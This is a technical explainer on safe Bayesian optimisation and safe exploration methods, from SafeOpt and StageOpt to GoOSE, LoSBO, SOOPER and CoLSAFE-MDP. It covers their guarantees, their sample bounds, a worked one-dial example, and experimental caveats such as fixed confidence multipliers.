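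The result depends on how far the model generalises from each violation. With a kernel that assumes very gradual change, two unsafe readings could push the estimate for setting 8 below 9%, and the method would return to settings near 3. It may not stay there, because each further trial near 3 leaves less to gain there, and setting 8 may eventually score highest again.

A crash model would lead to a similar sequence of trials, but the operator would record "failed" at settings 6 and 10 instead of readings. A failure budget could change the result. With a budget of two, the operator has no failures left after settings 6 and 10, cannot justify a trial with a 35% chance of being safe, and finishes with a value of 5. With a budget of three, the operator can take that risk and reach setting 8. If the first distant trial had happened to be at setting 8 instead of 6, a budget of one would have been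 enough.

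## How do methods that put safety first avoid unsafe trials?

With a failure budget of zero, the operator of the machine with one dial cannot try settings 6 and 10 to see what happens. Before trying a setting, the operator needs evidence from measurements at other settings that it is safe. Safety-first methods use those measurements to judge untried settings by assuming a limit on how fast the safety margin can change from one setting to the next.

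### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm of Sui and colleagues, takes this limit as a known constant $L$. For any two choices $x$ and $z$, $|q(x) - q(z)| \le L\,d(x,z)$, where $d$ is the distance between them. If the margin at $z$ is at least $l(z)$, the margin at $x$ is at least $l(z) - L\,d(x,z)$, and SafeOpt certifies $x$ when this lower bound is zero or more. With $L = 1$, if a choice has a margin of at least 2, SafeOpt certifies every choice within a distance of 2 from it, even if nobody has measured them.

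Before each trial, the computer goes through five steps:

1. It updates the confidence bounds for the objective and the constraint. It never loosens a bound, so the certified safe set cannot shrink.
2. It certifies every choice $x$ for which $l^q_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0$ at some already certified $z$.
3. It lists the *possible maximisers*. These are the certified choices whose upper bound $u^f_t(x)$ is at least as high as the best lower bound $l^f_t$ in the certified set. Every other certified choice is worse than one that the operator already has.
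4. It lists the *possible expanders*. These are the certified choices where a good reading could certify something new, because $u^q_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge 0$ for some uncertified $x'$.
5. It picks the choice with the widest confidence interval from the two lists, and the operator tries it.

In the fourth step, SafeOpt may measure a choice that cannot be the best, because the result could certify more choices as safe. In the 2015 paper, the constraint applies to the objective itself, so each choice has only one interval. Suppose the threshold $h$ and $L$ are both 1. Choice A has an objective between 4 and 6. Choice B, at the edge of the certified set, has one between 1.1 and 3.5. B cannot be the best choice, because A is worth at least 4. But B's margin could be as large as 2.5, which would certify choices up to 2.5 away. B's interval is also wider than A's (2.4 against 2), so SafeOpt measures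 B.

A simpler rule, Safe-UCB, would measure the certified choice with the highest upper bound, which is A. Sui and colleagues tested it on 100 random functions, with 100 different seeds for each, and its average regret was higher than SafeOpt's. It sometimes did not measure mediocre choices at the edge of the certified set, and so never reached the better region beyond them.

SafeOpt can stop once no interval on either list is wider than $\varepsilon$. It then recommends the certified choice with the highest lower bound on the objective.

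### The theorem and its sample bound

Suppose that the seed is safe, $L$ is correct and the confidence bounds are valid. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and, from trial $t^*$ onwards, the recommendation is within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice in the reachable safe set $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

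$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,\big(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^{-2})},$$

where $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of choices that the learner could certify with perfect measurements.

SafeOpt tries only choices that its rule certifies as safe. If the true margin lies above its lower bound everywhere, every certificate is correct, so SafeOpt never makes an unsafe trial.

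The sample bound comes from dividing the run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, the two lists can only shrink, and each trial reduces the uncertainty. After $n$ trials in a stage, the widest remaining interval is at most $\sqrt{C\beta_t^2\gamma_t/n}$, so it falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $C\beta_t^2\gamma_t/\varepsilon^2$ trials. By then, either the next trial enlarges the certified set or nothing is left to certify. Each enlargement adds at least one choice, so there are at most $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1$ stages. Multiplying the number of stages by the number of trials per stage gives the bound.

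The bound proves that SafeOpt finishes, but it is far too loose for planning an experiment. For 50 reachable choices, a noise level of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 177,000 trials, even with $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ fixed at the generously low values of 2 and 5. Measuring each choice 16 times would give equally narrow intervals in 800 trials. In the experiments, SafeOpt produced useful results on a grid of 2,500 choices within 100 trials.

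Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set in both cases. On the film data, it very rarely made an unsafe recommendation, whereas an unconstrained method soon made one.

### StageOpt

SafeOpt's final step compares uncertainty about the objective with uncertainty about the constraint, which is a problem when the two are different quantities. If the objective varies by hundreds of units and the safety margin by tenths, the objective will nearly always have the wider interval, so the certified set will hardly grow.

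*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. StageOpt first tries only possible expanders, always picking the one whose safety is most uncertain, until every expander's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. It then looks for the best choice in the certified set, by default trying the one with the highest upper bound on the objective. The stages can use different measurements, so a physician could ask a patient only about comfort at first and measure the benefit later.

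StageOpt has a theorem for each stage. The first has the same form as SafeOpt's sample bound and guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\delta$. The second bounds the number of further trials needed to come within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the best value in the region that the first stage certified. This second bound does not include the size of that region. The drawbacks of mapping the whole region first are covered in the next section.

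In simulations where the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the objective, StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good choice sooner. The researchers also adapted expected improvement with constraints to the safety-first formulation. To have a 90% chance of keeping all 100 trials in a run safe, they required each trial to have a 99.9% chance of being safe. This requirement was so strict that the method failed to find the best choice.

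They then used a version of StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia, who had an implanted 32-electrode array and practised gripping. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the method chose no unsafe stimulation pattern. The physicians were confident that it had certified the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, its choices outperformed the physicians' best pattern. This is encouraging evidence of safety in a demanding setting, but it comes from one patient, with no other method for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's response to stimulation stays the same. If the patient recovered some function during the ten weeks, that could explain part of the late improvement.

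### What happens on the machine with one dial

Suppose $L = 1$ and measurements are exact. The operator starts at setting 1, the safe seed, and measures $q(1) = 2$, which certifies every setting up to 3. Measuring $q(3) = 1$ then certifies setting 4, where the margin is $q(4) = 0$, so no further settings can be certified. The best certified choice is setting 3, with a value of 5. The operator never reaches setting 8, which has a value of 8.

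More trials would not help. The margin is zero at setting 4 and cannot change by more than 1 per unit, so at any setting $x$ between 0 and 4 it is at most $4 - x$. A certificate from $x$ therefore extends at most to setting 4. By the same argument, no certificate can cross an unsafe gap on any machine, as long as $L$ is correct.

The theorem still holds here because SafeOpt finds the best value, 5, in the reachable safe set, which is the range from 0 to 4. The theorem does not guarantee finding the best safe choice overall, and it does not limit how much the operator may be missing. SafeOpt avoids the two violations that expected improvement with constraints caused, but the operator could not tell from its data that another three units exist.

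A better seed could close the gap. If the operator also knew that setting 7.5 was safe and measured a margin of 0.5 there, SafeOpt would certify the range from 7 to 8 and find the value of 8. If the only seed were setting 4, where the margin is zero, SafeOpt could certify no other setting and the operator would be stuck there.

### Learning a function or a map safely

Some methods explore to learn a model rather than to find an optimum. The safe active learning method of Schreiter and colleagues uses one model of an engine's behaviour and a second, a Gaussian process classifier, to separate safe points from unsafe ones. Among the points classified as safe enough, the method measures the one where the first model is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a Gaussian process is greatest where the standard deviation is largest. Schreiter and colleagues proved an upper bound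 on the probability of failure and tested the method on a simple control problem, holding up an inverted pendulum.

On a real engine, moving from one operating point to another takes time, and every point on the way has to be safe too. One direct way to check a path is to draw many random versions of the safety function from the model and count how many cross the limit. Confirming a high probability of safety takes many draws because crossings are rare. Tebbe and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, derive a provable safety bound from the median of the most extreme value along the path. Estimating a median takes far fewer draws than estimating the probability of a rare event. Tests on a real engine supported their simulation results.

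### Being able to get there and back

A robot exploring terrain must be able to reach each location and return from it, and the location itself must be safe. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety as the ability to return. Most theory on exploration assumes *ergodicity*, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption often fails for physical systems because they can break. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return. They show that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves large cases efficiently. Their algorithm searches only some of the safe policies, so it may miss the best one.

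Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this condition with SafeOpt's certificates. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Its only goal is to map the safe ones. Starting from a set $S$ of safe states, it can add the states in

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}_\varepsilon(S), S\big).$$

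A new state must pass three tests: a margin measured in $S$ must certify it, a single action must lead to it from $S$, and a path through certified states must lead back to $S$. The bottom of a crater that a rover cannot climb out of may pass the first two tests but fails the third.

In each round, SafeMDP picks the possible expander with the greatest uncertainty, travels there by the shortest certified path and takes a measurement. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies the whole reachable region to within $\varepsilon$.

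The researchers tested SafeMDP on a height map of part of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the safety limit was 25°. After 525 measurements, SafeMDP had explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. They compared it with four alternatives:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| No return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path onwards |
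| No safety condition | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Safe, but always measuring the most uncertain state | No unsafe action, but explored only a small part of the area |

The last alternative corresponds to the method of Schreiter and colleagues. It was slow because many uncertain states lie well inside the certified region, and measuring them doesn't add to that region. This is a drawback if the aim is to map the safe region, but the measurements are useful to an engineer who wants an accurate model of an engine.

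The experiment was less strict than the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which aims for safety at each step separately, and certified safety with the model's confidence bounds instead of the constant $L$. They report that they had to tune the model's parameters to get both safety and good exploration, which a rover on unknown ground could not do in advance.

### When the guarantee fails

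All these guarantees depend on the safety of the seed, the limit $L$, and the width of the confidence bounds. If the seed is unsafe, the first trial may already violate the safety constraint. The other two conditions are harder to check than the seed's safety.

On the machine with one dial, the true limit $L$ is 1. If the operator believed it was 0.5, they would conclude from the margin of 2 at setting 1 that every setting up to 5 was safe, and the second trial could be a violation even with perfect measurements. Overestimating $L$ is safe but slow. With $L = 2$, the operator can certify settings only up to 2 after the first reading, and approaches setting 4 in ever smaller steps.

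Many researchers avoid choosing $L$ by using each choice's own lower confidence bound alone to certify it as safe. Sui and colleagues proposed this in 2015 as a practical option, and it became popular in robotics. Safety then depends entirely on the model and on the multiplier $\beta_t$.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the theoretical multiplier instead of a fixed value such as 2, 3 or 4. To test whether this matters in practice, they built 100 random functions of known complexity and generated 10,000 sets of measurements for each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the confidence bounds somewhere in 27% of the measurement sets on average, though the rate varied enormously between functions. The researchers took measurements from only a quarter of the range on which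 they checked the bounds, which makes such errors more likely.

Leaving the bounds causes a violation only if the learner then tries an unsafe choice, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They ran it 10,000 times on one function, with a valid $L$ and noisy measurements, and changed only the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, correct complexity bound | 0 |
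| Valid formula, complexity bound too low | 1,338 |

The valid formula allowed a failure probability of 1%, or about 100 runs. It comes from newer theory than SafeOpt's original one and is much less conservative. If the model assumes the correct noise level, it reads

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\log\det\!\big(I + K_t/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2\big) + 2\log(1/\delta)},$$

where $B$ is again the complexity bound, an upper limit on a quantity called the function's *RKHS norm*. The computer can calculate everything else from the data. The functions had a norm of 10, so the multiplier starts at about 13. With the incorrect value of 2.5 in the bottom row, it starts at about 5.5. This is more than twice as cautious as the usual 2 and still led to violations in 13% of runs.

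These rates apply to one artificial function with a demanding safety threshold, and real applications may be less demanding. Fiedler and colleagues accept that fixed multipliers have often worked on real robots, but they object that nobody can know beforehand whether a multiplier is large enough. An engineer who adjusts it until the violations stop has already caused some violations, which the safety-first formulation does not allow.

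The valid formula still requires choosing a value for $B$. The researchers knew the correct value in the experiment because they had built the function themselves. For a real machine, they know of no way to turn an engineer's knowledge into a number for the RKHS norm. Choosing a very large value to be safe can again prevent SafeOpt from certifying anything beyond the seed, and it is unclear what would count as "very large".

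### Replacing or estimating the missing bound

Fiedler and colleagues respond by taking the Gaussian process out of the safety test. Their method, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), requires the constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the measurement error. After a reading $y_t$ at $x_t$, it certifies every choice $x$ with

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t, x) \ge 0.$$

The true margin at $x_t$ is at least $y_t - E$, and the margin at $x$ can be lower than that at $x_t$ by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$, so the margin at $x$ is at least the left-hand side. If the seed is safe and the values of $L$ and $E are correct, no trial can be unsafe, so the guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$.

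Suppose the measurement error on the one-dial machine is at most 0.2. The reading at setting 1 then lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Depending on that reading, LoSBO certifies settings up to a point between 2.6 and 3, where 3 is the limit an exact measurement would give.

The Gaussian process still decides which certified choice to try next. If it is wrong, the search takes longer but stays safe, and the operator can change $\beta_t$ freely, even during a run. In tests on several classes of artificial functions, LoSBO also performed better than SafeOpt with the valid multiplier. The researchers have developed a variant for higher-dimensional problems, where SafeOpt's grid of choices becomes too large.

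LoSBO has drawbacks too. SafeOpt's proof that it eventually finds the best reachable choice no longer applies, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw none. No useful $E$ exists for the many sensors that occasionally have large errors. The learner also cannot safely estimate $L$ from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a later summary of this work, suggests getting $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Engineers are at least used to thinking about how strongly a machine reacts to a change in its settings, but not about RKHS norms.

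Tokmak and colleagues (2023, 2025) keep the norm and estimate it from data. The available calculations produce lower limits on the norm, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, but safety needs an upper limit. A function can always dip sharply between two measured points, so any estimate from data relies on a further assumption about how the function behaves where it hasn't been measured. The safety guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption.

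### Controlling how often violations happen

A more recent approach allows some violations but limits how often they occur, much like a failure budget. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) applies this approach to a case where the learner cannot fully measure the constraint. For example, a new blood pressure drug should not do much worse than the standard treatment would have done for the same patient. But a patient who gets the new drug does not get the standard one, so nobody observes how that patient would have done on the standard treatment.

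Their method, SafeOpt-CPC, fills the gap with *conformal prediction*, a technique that turns a predictor's past errors into a safety allowance. A model learns to predict outcomes under the standard treatment from one part of the existing records. The rest of the records show how far its predictions fall short. Adding roughly the 99th percentile of these shortfalls to a new prediction gives an upper limit $\hat{U}_t$, which the true outcome exceeds with a probability $\epsilon$ of at most 1%. The constraint is then

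$$q(x_t) = Y(x_t) - \hat{U}_t + \omega,$$

where $Y(x_t)$ is the outcome of the new treatment and $\omega$ is the loss that the physician is willing to tolerate.

SafeOpt-CPC also adjusts the multiplier $\beta_t$ during the run, using a rule from earlier work. The rule keeps a running score that rises after every violation and falls slightly after every safe trial. The multiplier grows with the score and becomes infinite when the score reaches 1, which leaves only the choices known to be safe from the start. With the settings in the experiments, each violation adds a little under 0.2, so five or six in quick succession would raise the score from 0 to 1. The method needs neither $B$ nor a correct Gaussian process because the violations that a poor model causes at first make the learner more cautious.

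The physician chooses the largest acceptable share of violations, $\alpha$. Some violations go unnoticed because the true standard outcome was above $\hat{U}_t$, so the method targets a stricter rate, $\alpha' = (\alpha - \epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\epsilon = 1\%$, the target rate is about 4%. If the constraint contains four estimated outcomes, each with its own $\epsilon$ of 1%, the target rate falls to about 1%.

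Avery and colleagues tested SafeOpt-CPC on a simulated chemical reaction, film recommendations and artificial functions, with $\alpha = 10\%$ and ten repetitions each. It kept violations below the permitted rate in all three. Most of the violations it counted were not real, because $\hat{U}_t$ is designed to overestimate how well the standard option would have done. A version given the standard option's true outcomes came closer to the permitted rate, and ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded it.

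When $\omega$ was small or the predictor was poor, SafeOpt-CPC often fell back on the standard option, which is safe but gives the learner little information about alternatives. The guarantee holds only if the old records are representative of the new cases or the researchers know how to reweight them. When the population changed and the method did not correct for the change, the guarantee no longer held.

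A guarantee that permits violations in 10% of trials is much weaker than SafeOpt's. It also does not limit how severe the violations are. Avery and colleagues write that controlling the rate alone is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones.

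## How much of the cost comes from mapping the whole safe region?

SafeOpt and StageOpt keep sampling at the edge of the certified safe set until they have determined the reachable region to within $\varepsilon$. Some of these trials can be pointless. In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues showed an example in which the best choice was already known to be safe, yet StageOpt kept running trials near the safety limit. The objective and the safety margin were the same function, so the choices at the limit were also the worst of the safe ones.

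The problem gets worse as the number of adjustable quantities grows. Suppose each dial on a machine has 100 safe positions. With one dial, the safe region has 2 settings at its edge. With two dials, it is a square with 396 edge settings, and with three, it is a cube with 58,808. A method does not have to measure all of them, because each reading also gives information about nearby settings. But the edge it has to cover still grows quickly, even though the best choice is a single setting.

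### How GoOSE decides what to measure

Turchetta and colleagues proposed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which uses an ordinary optimiser with no safety rules to look for the best choice. GoOSE investigates only whether the optimiser's proposals are safe.

It keeps two sets for this purpose. The first is the certified safe set. The second is the *optimistic safe set*, which contains every choice that future measurements could still certify. A choice $x$ belongs to the optimistic set if

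$$u^q_t(z) - L\,d(x,z) - \varepsilon \ge 0$$

for some $z$ that is already in the set. GoOSE starts from the certified choices and repeats this rule until nothing new qualifies. SafeOpt's certification rule has the same form, but uses the lower bound $l^q_t(z)$ and leaves out $\varepsilon$. Choices outside the optimistic set are either unsafe or impossible to certify at the chosen accuracy, so the optimiser may not propose them.

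The method then runs as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a choice $x^\star$ from the optimistic safe set.
2. If $x^\star$ is certified, the operator tries it and gives the result to the optimiser, which makes its next proposal.
3. If $x^\star$ is not certified, GoOSE ranks the uncertified choices in the optimistic set by how much it would help to certify them on the way to $x^\star$.
4. It finds the highest-ranked choice $z$ that one good reading could certify. This requires a certified choice $x$ whose interval is still wider than $\varepsilon$ and for which $u^q_t(x) - L\,d(x,z) \ge 0$. If several choices $x$ qualify, the operator measures the safety of the one with the widest interval.
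5. GoOSE updates both sets. If $x^\star$ is now certified, the operator tries it. If $x^\star$ has dropped out of the optimistic set, the optimiser has to propose something else. Otherwise GoOSE returns to step 3.

On a machine with two dials, for example, the optimiser might propose a setting to the upper right of the certified set. SafeOpt could run its next trial at the lower left if its uncertainty was greatest there. GoOSE would measure only where a good reading could certify a setting on the way to the proposed one.

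The user chooses the ranking in step 3. Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking each choice by the minimum path cost from it to $x^\star$ through the optimistic set. If every choice gets the same rank, GoOSE explores as SafeMDP does, so full mapping is a special case of the method.

### The guarantee is no better than for full mapping

If the seed is safe and the assumptions about $q$ hold, GoOSE never makes an unsafe trial, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its safety measurements are limited by SafeOpt's sample bound with $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ in place of $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1$. In the earlier example with 50 reachable choices, the limit is about 173,000 measurements instead of 177,000. This doesn't include the trials in which the operator measures the objective.

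It is hard to imagine a method of this kind having a better worst case, because the optimiser may propose choices beyond one stretch of the safe region's edge after another, and GoOSE then has to investigate them all. The theorem holds for every ranking, good or bad, so the saving from a good ranking has to be measured in experiments.

The theory does guarantee that the operator ends up trying the same proposals the optimiser would have made if someone had given it a suitable safe region at the start. An optimiser with a proven regret bound therefore keeps that bound within the safe region, apart from the extra safety measurements.

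### What GoOSE saved in tests

Turchetta and colleagues first compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions, 40 in one dimension and 10 in two, counting safety measurements as well as trials of the objective. GoOSE's average regret fell faster in both cases. Its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where more of the safe region's edge is irrelevant to the optimum, but ten functions are a small sample. The objective was also again the same function as the safety margin, which favours GoOSE because the optimiser gains little by proposing points near the safety limit. If the best choices lie at the edge of the safe region, as they did for the jumping robot, GoOSE's advantage could be much smaller.

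In the other tests, the researchers generated 800 grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 tiles, and counted the measurements each method needed to find its first safe path to a given destination. SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. SafeMDP cannot use the destination, so the factor of 2.5 shows how much knowing it helps.

They also simulated a rover in 64 scenarios on maps of 16 places on Mars. Here they included SEO, a method Wachi and colleagues published in 2018. SEO compares the best plans in the optimistic and certified safe sets and explores where the difference between them makes exploring worthwhile. The table gives averages relative to SafeMDP, which is 100% in each row.

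| Relative to SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE took the fewest measurements, but its rover's route cost about 18 times as much as SEO's, so which method is cheaper depends on the relative cost of measuring and travelling. SEO is designed to keep the route short, whereas GoOSE ranked targets without considering the rover's current position. The researchers suggest ranking distant targets lower, which would be easy to do. SEO has to solve two planning problems at every step and may never find a path, even if a safe one exists. GoOSE is guaranteed to find the shortest path it can certify.

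That guarantee does not strictly cover these tests. The researchers fixed the confidence multiplier at 3 instead of using the theoretical value, and certified choices using only the confidence bounds, without the constant $L$. They say this is safe in practice and explores more efficiently, but Fiedler and colleagues later showed that fixed multipliers can fail. The percentages are therefore for a faster, less cautious version than the one in the theorem.

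### Stopping the map early

Another way to save trials is to map the safe region as before but stop once a larger map can no longer help. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) does this with SNO-MDP, a method that first explores the safe region and then collects reward.

In the stopping test, which runs after each measurement, the agent plans as if every certified state had the lowest reward that the data allow and every uncertified state in the optimistic safe set had the highest. If the best plan stays inside the certified region, leaving it cannot earn more reward, so the agent stops mapping and starts collecting reward. On the machine with one dial, the operator can stop mapping if setting 3 is worth at least 5 and no uncertified setting can be worth more than 4.5.

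This test often lets exploration run too long, because it treats every uncertified state as safe. A second version weights each such state by its probability of being safe. A setting worth up to 9 with a 40% chance of being safe counts as 3.6, which is less than the 5 already available. This version stops exploring sooner and is just as safe, but its final policy is no longer proven to be near-optimal.

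Wachi and Sui tested their method on a Martian map of 40 by 30 cells. They reported the total reward from the episode as a share of what an agent would collect if it knew the safe states and the rewards from the start.

| Method | Share of the achievable reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |
| SNO-MDP, full mapping | 0.49 |
| SEO | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, stopping test | 0.78 |
| SNO-MDP, stopping test weighted by probability | 0.81 |

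No method took an unsafe action. The three SNO-MDP rows differ only in when the mapping stops. Full mapping lost 0.51 of the achievable reward, and the two stopping tests reduced the loss to 0.22 and 0.19, so unnecessary mapping caused roughly 60% of the loss in this experiment. Safety doesn't account for all of the rest, since the agent also had to learn where the rewards were. The split comes from one map and one randomly drawn reward function, so it could be quite different elsewhere.

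### Goal-directed exploration for vehicles

GoOSE works on a finite set of choices or a grid of states with simple moves. A car has momentum and cannot jump to wherever a measurement would be most useful. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to such systems, assuming that engineers know how the vehicle moves but not where the obstacles are.

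Before each measurement, their method finds the best destination in the optimistic safe set and the best one in the certified set. If the certified destination is at least as good, the vehicle drives there and stops exploring. Otherwise, it measures at whichever certified place is closest to the optimistic destination among those with uncertainty of at least $\varepsilon$. Every plan must include a safe way back. In the most efficient version, SageMPC, the vehicle replans after each measurement, usually without having to drive back first.

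The paper also improves the worst case. SafeOpt's proof divides a run into stages and multiplies by the number of choices. Prajapat and colleagues instead add up the squared widths of the intervals at the measured points. Each width is at least $\varepsilon$, and the total cannot exceed $C\beta_n^2\gamma_n$, so the number of measurements $n$ satisfies

$$n\,\varepsilon^2 \le C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n.$$

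The number of choices no longer appears in the limit. With the values from the earlier example, the limit falls from about 177,000 measurements to about 3,500. Goal direction doesn't explain this improvement, because the same limit applies when the vehicle maps the whole region. So part of the higher limit in the older theorems came from the method of proof, not from the safety requirement.

In 40 simulated runs across 10 environments, every variant of the method reached the best position it could safely reach. Replanning after each measurement saved time compared with returning to the start. The researchers did not compare the goal-directed runs with runs in which the vehicle mapped the whole safe region first, so the results do not show how much time the goal saved.

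### Expanding first in reinforcement learning

When the agent learns a whole policy, the certified set consists of policies instead of settings or places, and mapping it means running policies that may earn no reward. ActSafe, introduced in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), works this way. It learns a model of how the system responds to actions. In the first stage, it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy expected to visit the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. As the model improves, more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent starts to maximise reward.

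The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every episode respects the cost limit and that the final policy is near-optimal among the reachable ones. The bound on the number of episodes is again very loose. It grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. In the tests closest to the theory, which used a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe learned a useful model in ten episodes of exploration and incurred no safety cost.

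Other experiments show that exploring without regard to reward is sometimes worthwhile. In three navigation tasks, the agent got no hints about the direction of the goal, so an agent that pursued only the reward had nothing to guide its exploration. It did much worse than ActSafe, which violated the constraint once, in one of the three tasks. These tasks do not separate the benefit of a larger safe set from the benefit of finding the reward.

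### SOOPER's single objective

Wendl and colleagues, whose SOOPER method appeared in January 2026, raise two objections to expanding the safe region first. The agent has to learn an extra policy unrelated to its task, which wastes computation and exploration. The performance guarantee also covers only the final policy, so the agent can perform arbitrarily poorly during the expansion stage. This matters for a machine that has to do useful work while it learns.

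SOOPER switches to a conservative policy whenever the cost budget is at risk. Its new idea is to train the more ambitious policy in a learned model of the world, where an episode ends when the real system would switch. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from there. If the conservative policy would earn 20 from some point, and an alternative route that never triggers the switch would earn 50, the agent learns to take the alternative. If no such route exists, it loses nothing by letting the conservative policy take over.

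Safety is now part of the model, so the agent can use ordinary reinforcement learning with no separate constraint. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, it maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \big(R_t + \lambda\,U_t\big),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ in the practice model and $U_t$ is the model's uncertainty about what the agent's action will do at that step. The factor $\lambda$ is the sum of two weights, one for exploring and one for expanding the safe set. The second term is a bonus for visiting uncertain states. It encourages the agent to look for reward and to enlarge the set of safe policies at the same time, but a large reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

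Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode meets the cost budget with high probability and that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They divide the regret into what the agent loses because its practice model is inaccurate and what it loses by switching to the conservative policy unnecessarily. Both parts shrink as the model improves. They measure regret against the best policy that meets the budget, without restricting that policy to a reachable set. This is possible because the proof assumes that the conservative policy is at least as safe as the optimal policy from every state, which is far more than a typical safe seed provides.

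SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated tasks, using a conservative policy from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, it roughly doubled the conservative policy's reward and met the constraint throughout five separate training runs. But the main comparisons do not include ActSafe, so they do not measure how much an expansion stage would have hurt performance.

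### Exploring only when necessary

In May 2026, Vignola, Lee and colleagues published a direct comparison in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They object that a bonus like SOOPER's needs careful tuning, because the agent explores irrelevant regions if the bonus is too large and settles too early if it is too small. Several of them also co-wrote the SOOPER paper.

SBSRL replaces the bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that a policy must be expected to encounter. The agent chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet this minimum. If the most rewarding policy already meets it, exploration sacrifices no predicted reward. To stay safe, the agent draws many random versions of the system's behaviour from its model and accepts only policies that stay below a slightly reduced cost limit in all of them.

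On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe, one of which explored without reward for its first three episodes and the other for its first five. The minimum made little difference in SBSRL's first episode, because the most rewarding policy was already informative. The comparison supports the objection to expanding the safe region first, but it comes from only five repetitions of one simple task. On a real car, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and remained safe in three repetitions.

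SBSRL needs more exploration in theory than in practice. It stops exploring only when no safe policy would encounter enough uncertainty to justify continuing, so the proof of near-optimality still requires an accurate model across the whole set of certified policies, although the agent can earn reward while learning it.

### Saving computing time instead of trials

CoLSAFE-MDP, the method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026), reduces computing time instead. The computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small processor. CoLSAFE-MDP estimates each cell's safety with a weighted average of nearby measurements. It stores running totals for every cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals within a fixed radius, so each update takes the same time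 however much data there is.

On a Martian map, CoLSAFE-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP with its stopping test. CoLSAFE-MDP made no unsafe moves and SNO-MDP made one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the first figure cannot be a count of different safe cells, because the map has 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. SNO-MDP should certify fewer states anyway, since its stopping test is meant to avoid certifying states that the agent doesn't need.

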